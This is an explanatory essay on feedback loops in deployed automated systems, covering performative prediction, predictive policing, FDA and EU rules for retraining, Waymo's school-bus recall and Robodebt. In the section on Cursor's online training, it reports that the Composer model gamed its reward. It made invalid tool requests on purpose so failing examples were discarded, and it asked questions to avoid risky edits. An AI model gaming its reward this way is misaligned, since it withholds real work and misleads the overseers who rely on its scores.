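The first quantity, ε, is how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. γ describes how sharply the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, curves upwards around its lowest point. β limits how fast the loss's slope can change when the model or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the bank's case, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal, so the condition is just that e lies between −1 and 1.

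All the assumptions matter. The hospital alert violates the limit on ε, because a tiny change in predicted risk, from just above 25% to just below, changes the treatment and therefore the data. If the loss does not curve sharply enough around its lowest point, retraining can swing back and forth forever, even when the model barely influences the data. A neural network's loss, as a function of its parameters, generally fails this requirement. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the problem in terms of the model's predictions instead.

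*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining settles in a wider range of cases if it also uses data from earlier rounds. Suppose an app predicts the delay on a road. If it predicted no delay, the delay would be 25 minutes, but each predicted minute sends enough drivers elsewhere to cut the actual delay by a minute and a half. From a first prediction of 12 minutes, retraining on the latest data alone gives 7, 14.5, 3.25 and 20.1, with swings that keep growing. If the app averages the data from the last two rounds, the predictions after 12 and 7 are 10.75, 11.7, 8.2 and 10.1, which approach the stable value of 10. Averaging would not help the bank with e = 1.2, because its numbers keep rising and their average would rise too.

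A stable point is not necessarily a good one. At 20%, half of the defaults happen only because the bank predicted them. But the predictions are exactly right on average, so checking their accuracy would give no one a reason to change the model.

A stable model also does not necessarily make the smallest errors. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose chance of heads rises with the model's prediction. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the model predicts 50%, and each percentage point added to the prediction raises the chance of heads by a tenth of a point. The stable prediction is 72.2%, which is also how often the coin lands heads. A model that predicted 75% would have a slightly smaller average squared error, even though the coin would land heads only 72.5% of the time, because the higher prediction makes the outcome less uncertain. Judging models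 by their errors can therefore favour one that makes people more predictable. When predictions have little effect on the data, the stable model and the model with the smallest error are close together, but both are defined by error, not by whether the borrowers are better off.

### Predictive policing

Software can also distort its training data by influencing which outcomes anyone observes. An employer learns how well the people it hired perform, but not how the rejected applicants would have done. Policing has the same problem, because officers find crime where they patrol. If the software trains on what they find and sends them back to the same places, it may never collect the evidence that would correct it.

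Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this with an urn. One officer covers two districts, A and B. Each morning the officer draws a ball from the urn, goes to A if it is red or B if it is black, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes in. The model favours the software by assuming that the officer finds crime at the district's true rate and that this rate stays fixed however often the officer visits. The software keeps only a count, and in the basic model only the officer's own discoveries enter it. The aim is for each district's share of patrols to equal its share of crime.

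Even if both districts have the same crime rate, the patrols may still be split unevenly, because the long-run share that goes to A is a random draw from a beta distribution that depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one district will get more than three quarters of the patrols. With 60 red balls and 40 black ones, A's share is likely to stay near 60% however long the officer works. The starting balls represent past crime records, so an old imbalance in the records can last indefinitely.

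If the crime rates differ even slightly, the district with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols, though this may take a very long time. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, one starting ball each, and luck favouring neither district, the ratio of B's count to A's grows only as the eleventh root of B's count. B would need about 31 billion recorded crimes to get nine tenths of the patrols. Over any realistic period, the starting records and early luck matter more than this difference in rates.

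Software that discards old records ends up sending all patrols to one area much sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use, and gave each record a 1% chance of disappearing every day. The busier area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share moved towards 100% over 1,000 simulated days. Including crimes that residents report reduces the error, because people call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, the paper's formula gives the busier area about 60% of the patrols, which is still too high.

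The proposed correction discards some records of discovered crimes before they reach the software. Suppose patrols go to A on 90% of days and to B on 10%, and both districts have a crime rate of 10%. In 1,000 days the officer finds 90 crimes in A and ten in B. If the police keep each record with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols, they keep 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B, which is nine from each. The remaining records are evidence that the districts have the same crime rate. The correction discards 82 of the 100 records, and it requires the police to log how likely the patrol was to go to each district.

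Ensign and colleagues also tried the correction on a simulation of PredPol, a commercial product that Los Angeles and other US cities were using. Each day they retrained it on the previous 180 days of data. Without the correction, its allocation of patrols varied wildly from run to run and did not settle at the right level. With the correction, the allocation was still noisy but varied around the right level.

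These results come from a model and simulations, so they show that the loop can arise, but not how much it has affected any city. The urn model keeps crime rates fixed, but Perdomo and colleagues note that patrols may deter crime. If they do, a heavily patrolled district would produce fewer discoveries per visit, which would work against the runaway effect. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge, however, that their correction might fail if reports and discoveries do not match the true crime rates. If residents report crime as unevenly as they report fallen trees, the police could remove the loop and still send too few officers to a district whose residents seldom call. The aim is also open to dispute, since a city might prefer to send patrols where they prevent the most harm or where residents want them.

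### Retraining every few hours

A feedback loop can't run faster than outcomes arrive. The hospital alert needs 30 days for each round, but a coding assistant can record within seconds whether a programmer accepted its suggestion. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has used this quick feedback from live use to retrain models several times a day.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained in September 2025 how the company does this for Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the training, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected score for showing a suggestion is

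0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model gains by making a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%. Cursor's staff choose this threshold, and training finds out when a suggestion meets it. Each round, from releasing a version to collecting the data for the next, took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together, these figures mean that users accepted about as many suggestions as before with fewer interruptions. But acceptance was also what the training rewarded, so it is weak evidence that the code was better.

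In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reported that Cursor was doing the same with Composer, a model that writes and edits code on a user's instructions. The company turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it for serious regressions and releases the new version if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison run on live users, 2.28% more of Composer's edits stayed in users' code and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

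Composer also found ways to score well without doing the work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. The model learned to make such requests deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not lower its score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

In the other case, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it did not write. This was harder to recognise, since questions are often useful and each conversation could have looked normal on its own. Staff noticed through monitoring that the share of responses with edits was falling, and they changed the reward.

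Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with real users than in simulated tests, because people who need working code notice when they don't get it. This is plausible for a broken request, but less so for code that runs but contains a security flaw, which a user may accept and keep. Their argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want, and the experiments on approval show that it can easily fail to. Frequent retraining leaves little time to discover such a failure. If the bank in the earlier example could learn its outcomes at once and retrained every five hours with e = 1.2, its predicted default rate would go from zero to 74% in about a day.

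### Changes that regulators approve in advance

Laws on product safety usually assume that a regulator or assessor examines a finished product. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A company that had to wait for a decision on every retraining could hardly retrain each month. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

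The FDA's nonbinding guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides such a plan into three parts, which the August 2025 reissue keeps. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release each new version, along with the results each version must achieve. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effects.

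One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms, provided that it still detects nearly as many unstable patients as the original. The FDA leaves the numbers open, but if the original detected 90% of unstable patients, for example, the plan might require a retrained version to detect at least 88%. If a retrained version passes, the manufacturer updates the label, tells users and releases it. If that version also turns out to predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer cannot advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan did not cover it.

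The FDA wants the protocol to state that a version that fails its tests will not be used unless the cause of the failure is found to be unrelated to the plan and a repeat test succeeds. It also asks whether the manufacturer has planned how to roll back an update. Updates may differ between hospitals and may be automatic, but the FDA suggests setting clear boundaries for automatic ones. A manufacturer that departs from its plan generally breaks the law. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found such plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 17%.

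A plan need not involve learning from use. Fibresolve, a program that reads chest scans for signs of a lung-scarring disease, was updated to a second version under its plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes the manufacturer, describes the new version, which also considers a patient's age, sex and lung capacity. This was a single planned change, and the company trained the new part on data from the patients it had used to develop the original. On 300 other patients, the new version found 37 of the 83 with the disease and the old one found 34, a difference that could be due to chance. The plan allowed the new version to find up to ten percentage points fewer of the patients with the disease, or about eight of these 83, as long as it still met the minimum standards for the original.

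The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". Changes do not count as substantial if the provider fixed them in advance and described them in the technical documentation at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed this description must be. "Monthly retraining on new patient data" might be enough, or the provider might have to state the sources, tests and limits, as in the United States. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes that a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, so a hospital that retrained the alert on its own patients' data outside the company's plan could take on the company's duties.

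Article 15 of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for later operation. They must also address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. The policing problem fits this description. A developer could respond by filtering discoveries as Ensign and colleagues propose, or by sending a few patrols at random, but the article doesn't prescribe a method or a test for whether the loop has been removed.

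These rules do not yet apply to medical devices and may change before they do. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, explain that the Commission may limit the Act's requirements for devices where EU device law gives equivalent protection. In December 2025 the Commission proposed adding predetermined change plans to the device law as well. Freyer and colleagues welcome this because the cost of a new assessment often leads manufacturers to sell devices with a fixed model. But they object that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee, which excludes much of what a continuously learning system might do.

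### Approving a range of changes

A reviewer can examine a single version before approving it, but approving a range of future changes means approving a rule for deciding which versions are acceptable before any of them exist. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* therefore suggests that a provider that declares an accuracy should also state an upper limit on the probability that a retrained version will fall short of it.

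The rule can catch a decline only in what is measured. Suppose the old version of an alert catches 800 of 1,000 dangerously ill patients, including 40 of the 50 who have kidney disease. A new version also catches 800, but none of the patients with kidney disease. It passes any test of the overall rate, but a person who looked through the missed cases would probably reject it. The FDA recommends considering performance in particular groups of patients, but someone has to think of kidney disease before writing the plan.

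Small permitted losses can also add up. If each update may lower the share of patients an alert catches by two percentage points, an alert that began at 80% could fall to 60% after ten updates without failing a test. The FDA asks manufacturers to compare each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor, which prevents this.

Frequent retraining makes the gate's error rate matter more. A company that produces a version every five hours tests about 1,750 a year. If one in ten is unacceptable and the gate wrongly passes 5% of those, about nine bad versions a year go into use. At the same rates, a company with one update a year would release a bad version about once in 200 years. Frequent releases also let a company replace a bad version within hours, but only if someone notices the fault, and the next version may inherit it.

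Requiring approval for every change is not always the stronger form of control. An official who sees the same test results each month may start approving changes without much thought, and a known fault stays in use while its repair waits for approval. For the beta-blocker fault, a plan that let the company add the medication list as soon as the new version passed its tests would protect patients sooner. Some decisions can sensibly be made in advance, such as how many extra false alarms ward staff can handle for each additional patient found.

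A plan is weakest when the rule itself turns out to be wrong. Every version of Composer would have earned the same reward for asking questions, so a new version would not have cured the habit. Staff had to notice the fall in edits, understand its cause and change the reward. Under an FDA plan, the manufacturer would generally have to apply for authorisation again before changing the rule, so fixing faults that nobody foresaw would still require the slow approval that the plan avoids for ordinary updates.

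## Turning a finding into a changed design

Five incident forms about patients on beta blockers can show the company where its alert goes wrong, but someone still has to explain the misses, decide what to do, change the software and check the result on the wards. The finding can get lost when the work passes from one person to the next, even if each of them does their job properly.

### Controllers with a wrong model

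Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, offers a way to look for such gaps in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She treats an accident as a failure of control, not just a chain of broken parts. A controller is a person, an organisation or a piece of software that acts on a process to keep it safe. It needs a goal, a way to act, feedback, and a model of the process's current state and how it will respond. If feedback is missing, late or false, the model stops matching the process, and the controller may do something that would have been right in a different situation.

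NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander this way in 1999. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the jolt triggered the sensors that detect touchdown. Although no part had broken, the software registered a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

The hospital alert has controllers at six levels, and the model at each level can be wrong.

| Controller and what it acts on | Error in its model | Feedback that would correct it | How the finding gets lost |
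|---|---|---|---|
| Alert software, on the nurses' attention | A normal pulse means low risk | The patient's medication list | The software doesn't read the list |
| Nurse, on the patient's care | No alert means no hurry | The patient's condition at the bedside | She treats him but puts the miss down to bad luck |
| Hospital safety office, on how staff use the alert | The misses are unrelated | Forms from all five wards | Staff file the forms by ward and never compare them |
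| Company designers, on the software | The alert works as it did in tests | The forms, matched with drug records | Customer support closes each case because the alert ran as designed |
| Company managers, on the designers' time | The fault affects few patients | An estimate of missed patients across all customers | The fault reaches them as a technical ticket with no such estimate |
| Regulator, on the company | The company would notice a serious fault | Reports from many hospitals | Nurses catch most of the patients in time, so few cases are reportable |

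Leveson wants investigators to ask why each controller's action seemed right at the time. If they stop at the nurse, the hospital will remind nurses to look at their patients, and the software won't change. Asking the same question about the designers leads investigators to the support desk that closed the cases.

Leveson also warns about changing one part of a system and leaving the rest as it was. Suppose the hospital tells nurses to examine everyone on beta blockers by hand, and the company then adds the medication list to the alert. Unless someone tells the nurses, they will go on doing checks they may no longer need. A later version might also drop the list after the nurses have stopped checking.

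A weakness of the method is that an investigator who already knows about an accident can nearly always find some feedback that would have prevented it. Leveson's diagram doesn't show which of the six gaps to close first, and closing all of them would be expensive.

How much explanation a decision needs depends on the action. Five forms are enough to justify extra checks on patients who take beta blockers, because a wrong guess would waste only some of the nurses' time. A new version of the software affects every patient in every hospital that uses it, so the company should first match the missed cases against pharmacy records and test the change on stored data.

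### Correcting an error or revising the goal

In *Organizational Learning* (1978), Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguish two ways an organisation can respond to an error. In single-loop learning, people change what they do but keep the goal. In double-loop learning, they also question the goal. Argyris compared single-loop learning to a thermostat that turns on the heat whenever the room falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Double-loop learning would include reconsidering whether 68 was the right setting.

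Cursor responded to its coding model's invalid tool requests with single-loop learning. The company still wanted edits that users would keep, and it fixed a gap in how the reward measured those edits.

A well-known case from US healthcare required the other kind. Hospitals used commercial software to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The software scored patients by how much it predicted they would cost, on the theory that sicker patients cost more. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The health system had spent less on Black patients with the same needs, so the software gave them lower scores. Giving equally sick patients an equal chance of a place would have raised the share of Black patients among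 those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

More accurate predictions would not have helped, because the software already predicted costs about equally well for both groups. A company that monitored only its prediction errors would have found nothing wrong. The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which confirmed the result on its own data from about 3.7 million patients. Together they tried a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, and the excess illness among Black patients with the same score fell by 84%. The trial used stored data, and the paper does not show what happened to patients afterwards.

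Double-loop learning is harder partly because it threatens the people who set the goal. Argyris found that managers often avoid discussing errors that would embarrass them, and also avoid discussing this avoidance. An engineer can add an input to the cost software, but only senior people at the company could decide that it should stop predicting costs. It also isn't sensible to question the goal after every fault, since designers need a fixed goal to test new versions against. But if that goal leaves out the relevant moral reasons, as the goal of predicting costs left out need, single-loop correction will not make the system meet the tracking condition.

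### Corrective actions and who can order them

A corrective action is a step that someone takes because of a finding. It need not change the software.

| Action | What it would mean for the alert | Who can take or order it |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Add the medication list to the inputs | Provider |
| Retraining | Train a new version on records that include the missed patients | Provider |
| Narrower use | Stop relying on the alert for patients on beta blockers | Deployer on its own wards; provider for all customers; regulator |
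| New operator training | Teach nurses which patients the alert misses | Deployer, with information from the provider |
| Recall | Correct or disable the copies that hospitals already use | Provider; regulator if the provider refuses |
| Withdrawal | Stop supplying the alert to new customers | Provider; regulator if the provider refuses |

"Recall" means different things in different laws. In the EU's AI Act, it means getting a system back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it. Under US rules for vehicles and medical devices, a recall can be a software update that takes minutes and leaves the product with its owner.

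Restricting how a system is used is often the fastest protection, because it can be done before anyone has found a repair. Waymo did this in spring 2026 after discovering that on faster roads its driverless taxis might slow for a flooded lane but not stop, as it reported to NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It had no final remedy yet, so it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. According to NHTSA, all the affected cars had these interim changes by 20 April. New operator training can be just as quick but is less reliable, because every operator has to remember it on every shift.

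#### The duty in the EU's AI Act

Under Article 20 of the Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system doesn't comply with the Act must immediately make it comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate, and must inform distributors and deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes at once with the deployer who reported it, and notify the authorities. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a system in breach can order corrective action and set a deadline of at most 15 working days. These duties start on the same dates as the other high-risk rules.

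The duty to repair under Article 20 depends on a breach of the Act, and a system can have a fault without breaching it. An alert that catches 80% of dangerously ill patients, the rate stated in its documentation, might comply even if every patient it misses takes beta blockers. But the Act also requires a provider to assess and deal with risks found through post-market monitoring. A company that knew about the beta blockers and did nothing would probably break that rule, which would trigger Article 20. Article 20 does not separately require the provider to check that a correction worked, so this falls to its ordinary monitoring.

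#### When three companies share one system

Suppose that instead of adding the pharmacy's medication list, the company buys access to another developer's language model to pick out the drugs in the nurses' notes. When a note says "beta blocker stopped Tuesday", the model sometimes lists the drug as one the patient is still taking. The hospital sees the patients, the alert company sees the outputs, and only the model's developer can retrain it.

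Each can act without the others. The hospital can tell nurses to check the drug by hand, and the alert company can reword its instructions to the model, compare the answers with pharmacy records or buy a different model. These measures protect the alert company's customers, but other products built on the same model keep the fault. The developer may never hear of it, and even if it does, the notes that would explain the error belong to the hospital's patients. The developer can also unknowingly create a new fault by replacing the model with a version that is better at most tasks but worse at reading nurses' abbreviations.

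The AI Act mainly requires information to pass from the developer towards the hospital. Developers of general-purpose models must document their models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them. Under Article 25, a supplier of components for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical help it needs to comply. Article 20 doesn't require the provider to tell the supplier about a fault. A careful company would therefore have the contract cover fault reports to the supplier, along with advance notice of new versions and the right to keep using the old one for a time.

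### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Medical devices show how often a finding leads to at least a formal correction. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Patel and colleagues matched 950 AI-enabled devices authorised by the FDA by November 2024 with the agency's recall records. They found 182 recalls of 60 devices, 6% of the total. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

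Recalls were concentrated among devices for which the manufacturer had reported no clinical validation, meaning no test of performance on patients. Most AI devices reach the US market after the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing product, usually without a new clinical trial, so the first year of ordinary use may be the first serious test. If so, many of these recalls corrected faults that a clinical study could have found before any patient depended on the device.

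The study cannot establish that, because it compared existing devices and did not assign any of them to validation. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. They probably sell more units, which gives them more chances to discover a fault, and they may have larger departments for handling complaints. A recall also means that someone noticed a problem and acted, which is partly good news. The 890 devices without a recall may include some excellent products and some whose faults nobody has reported.

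There seems to be no comparable count for AI incidents in general. The public databases describe what went wrong, but their editors seldom learn whether the company later changed the system, and companies have no general duty to publish this. Even the device study, which counts recalls, does not show how many of the corrections worked.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Few AI products are better placed than Waymo's robotaxis to turn findings from operation into design changes. Waymo develops its own driving software, runs the taxi service and owns the cars, so a finding doesn't have to pass from one company to another. Its engineers can update the whole fleet within days.

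Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator, NHTSA. The cars had a feature that kept them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Leveson warns about this kind of mismatch, in which a change to one part makes an older part unsafe.

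Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. The same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car drove around the front of a stopped bus, close to children who were getting off. A media report of the Atlanta case led the regulator, NHTSA, to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and says it was highly likely that similar incidents had already happened. Waymo's engineers traced the cause that month while analysing a rise in such events. An internal safety committee approved a fix on 30 October, and every affected car had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case.

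#### The school district's evidence

Austin's school district had its own source of information, the cameras it had installed on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who pass them illegally, School Transportation News reports in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On 20 November 2025 the district's lawyers sent Waymo a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025), in which they counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, the car passed while a student was still in the road. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to the district that software updates were in place to resolve the issue. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the roads from 5.20 to 9.30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee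 that they would obey the law, but Waymo declined.

Waymo didn't finish installing the fix until 17 November, so those five violations didn't prove that it had failed. A violation on 1 December was stronger evidence. The bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the car passed it, according to a district official quoted in Fox Business's *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*.

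The regulator, NHTSA, was also pressing Waymo. On 24 November Tanya Topka, the head of its defect investigations, sent an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), asking whether Waymo had stopped running at school times, whether it had a suitable fix and whether it would file a recall. On 3 December a formal demand, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), asked for the causes of each incident, how Waymo had learned of it, every related design change since March 2020 and any planned for the next 120 days. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. A company that fails to answer such a request can face penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

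#### A recall that added no new fix

Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reported three days later that the company considered its recent fixes sufficient and would not suspend service around schools. The recall covered 3,067 driving systems but changed nothing on the road, because the remedy Waymo filed on 10 December was the update it had finished installing in November. In the filing, Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault, the latest from 14 November. It did not mention the violation of 1 December, which may have had a different cause but was an obvious reason to doubt that the problem was over.

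In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes. Waymo brought two cars and tested them for four hours. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed the tests. Tests in a car park can show whether a car recognises a bus's lights, but not how it behaves when surrounded by traffic.

An incident on 12 January 2026 showed that Waymo's November software fix could not have covered every cause. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped for the bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles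 also passed the bus. The November fix had changed what a car does when it calculates that it is in the way, which doesn't help if a person gives the car false information. The repair in this case might be a change to the assistant's training or to the picture on the assistant's screen, or a rule that the car waits whenever the answer is in doubt.

The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), the agency can make recommendations but cannot enforce them. Waymo's chief safety officer said that none of the incidents involved a collision and that he was confident the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers.

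#### Had the fix helped at all?

By mid-January, after about five more weeks of school, allowing for the Thanksgiving and winter breaks, the district had counted 24 violations, five more than in its November letter. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, it would have expected seven or eight more. If violations were independent of one another, there would be about a 24% chance of five or fewer if the fix had done nothing, and about a 32% chance of five or more if it had halved the rate. The count therefore fits a useless fix about as well as one that halved the rate, so the bus camera data could not show whether the update had "meaningfully improved" the cars' behaviour, as Waymo said.

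Philip Koopman, a researcher on the safety of automated vehicles, doubted the explanation. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he points out that in many of the videos the car never visibly slowed or stopped, whereas Waymo's report concerned cars that had stopped or were stopping. If he is right, Waymo fixed one cause but left at least one other.

Koopman also compared the cars with human drivers. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin and 24 violations, or 12 for every 100 cars, while he estimated around 1 for every 100 human drivers in the city. This comparison overstates the difference, because a taxi is on the road far more than a private car. By the regulator's estimates, a Waymo car drove about 1,000 miles a week, roughly four times as far as a typical American car. Per mile, the gap would be about threefold. Even so, the figures don't support the claim that Waymo's cars were better than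 people at this task.

The dispute was partly about the goal. Waymo answered the criticism by citing its overall record, with far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers have. Koopman holds that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent driver in each specific situation, so a good overall record would not excuse failures at school buses. He wanted Waymo to treat stopped school buses as outside the conditions its cars could handle, and to keep the cars away from them until it could prove it had fixed the problem. Waymo changed its software several times but never publicly accepted that standard, which in Argyris and Schön's terms is single-loop learning. Its position has some merit, since passengers who can't get a Waymo may travel with a worse driver. But the district had asked only for a pause of about eight hours on school days, and Waymo did narrow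 its service for flooded roads a few months later.

#### The state of the case in November 2026

Another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March 2026 while children were boarding. The NTSB added the incident to its investigation, as Talk1370 reported in *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

On 6 November the vehicle-safety regulator closed its first investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars. The query will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. According to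 Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the query can lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed.

The regulator's statement shows that the violations continued after the fix, but they may still have become rarer. Cars had been driving with the fault for about two months before the fix was complete, and the regulator then had almost a year to find further incidents. If there were 20 incidents in the first nine weeks and 25 in the next 30 weeks of school, most would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate would have fallen by more than 60%. Outsiders can't calculate the actual change because the regulator's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential. The best measure would be the share of encounters with stopped buses in which a car drove past. In December 2025,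 the regulator asked Waymo for the number of encounters, but neither has published it.

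## When feedback comes late or not at all

Waymo took eight weeks to install its first fix for the school-bus fault, and its cars kept passing stopped buses in the meantime. A fault does harm every day until someone repairs it, so a few figures are enough to estimate the harm from a slow feedback loop.

### What a delay costs

The harm that a fault adds before its repair is roughly

extra harm = extra error rate × uses per day × (days to detect + days to decide + days to release).

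At the second hospital with the alert, where misses rose from 2% to 3% after the heart patients moved in, reviewers needed 170 days to confirm the rise. Suppose the company then takes 30 days to decide on a repair and 60 to build, test and install it. With 100 patients a day, the result is

0.01 × 100 × (170 + 30 + 60) = 260

extra missed patients.

Each day saved at any stage spares one patient, but some stages have more days to save. If reviewers learned the outcomes of half the cases instead of a tenth, the time needed to collect 1,400 outcomes would fall from 140 days to 28. With the 30-day wait for each outcome, detection would take 58 days, a saving of 112 days. If the managers halved the time they took to decide, they would save 15 days. Reviewing 40 more charts a day at 15 minutes each would add ten hours of work a day. Nurses' checks by hand could also prevent most of the harm in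 the last 90 days, if someone has identified the drug as the cause by then.

The balance changes when a system is used far more often. If the error rate of a chatbot that handles ten million conversations a day rises by one percentage point, it makes 100,000 more errors each day. A provider that can quickly tell which answers are wrong will have enough cases to detect the rise within minutes. If its managers then spend 30 days deciding what to do, users get three million more wrong answers.

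The formula also assumes that the fault stays the same size. Suppose instead that the heart patients arrive gradually, and the number of extra misses per day grows by 0.01 every day. The total is 0.01 × 260² / 2, or 338, after 260 days and about 85 after 130 days. Halving the delay cuts the harm to a quarter, so fast feedback matters most when a fault is still growing.

### Robodebt

Government lawyers had identified the fault in Australia's Robodebt scheme before it began, but the decision to stop it took five years.

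The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and pursued people for welfare benefits that the government believed it had overpaid. It used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year, and compared the average with what the person had reported each fortnight while receiving benefits. Suppose a woman is out of work and claims benefits for half the year, then earns A$26,000 in the other half. Her average is A$1,000 a fortnight. She correctly reports no income for the 13 fortnights on benefits, but the software treats her as having failed to report A$1,000 in each.

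People could disprove a debt with payslips, some of them several years old. If they didn't, the debt was based on the average. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 such discrepancies a year by hand, and by late 2016 the system was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advise that averaging does not fit the law, which requires income for each fortnight | A cabinet proposal in early 2015 states that the scheme needs no new law |
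| January 2017 | After a wave of complaints, the Commonwealth Ombudsman opens an investigation | The Ombudsman's April report seeks clearer letters and better service, and leaves the question of legality open |
| March 2017 | A member of the appeals tribunal, Terry Carney, rules that an average alone cannot prove a debt | The government does not appeal and continues the scheme |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz gives draft advice that averaging is unlawful | The department never asks for a final version |
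| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that the debts are unlawful | The government stops relying on averages alone in November |

Carney's ruling shows how a complaint can succeed without changing the design. It cancelled one person's debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and they did not bind anyone in other cases. An appeal might have produced a public ruling that applied to everyone, but only the government had a reason to appeal, and it stood to lose. Officials also corrected individual debts when people went to court. When Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019, they recalculated her debt and reduced it to zero. When Deanna Amato sued a few months later, they obtained her real fortnightly earnings, and her debt of about A$2,750 fell to A$1.48. Her case continued, and that November the government conceded that the debt had been unlawful.

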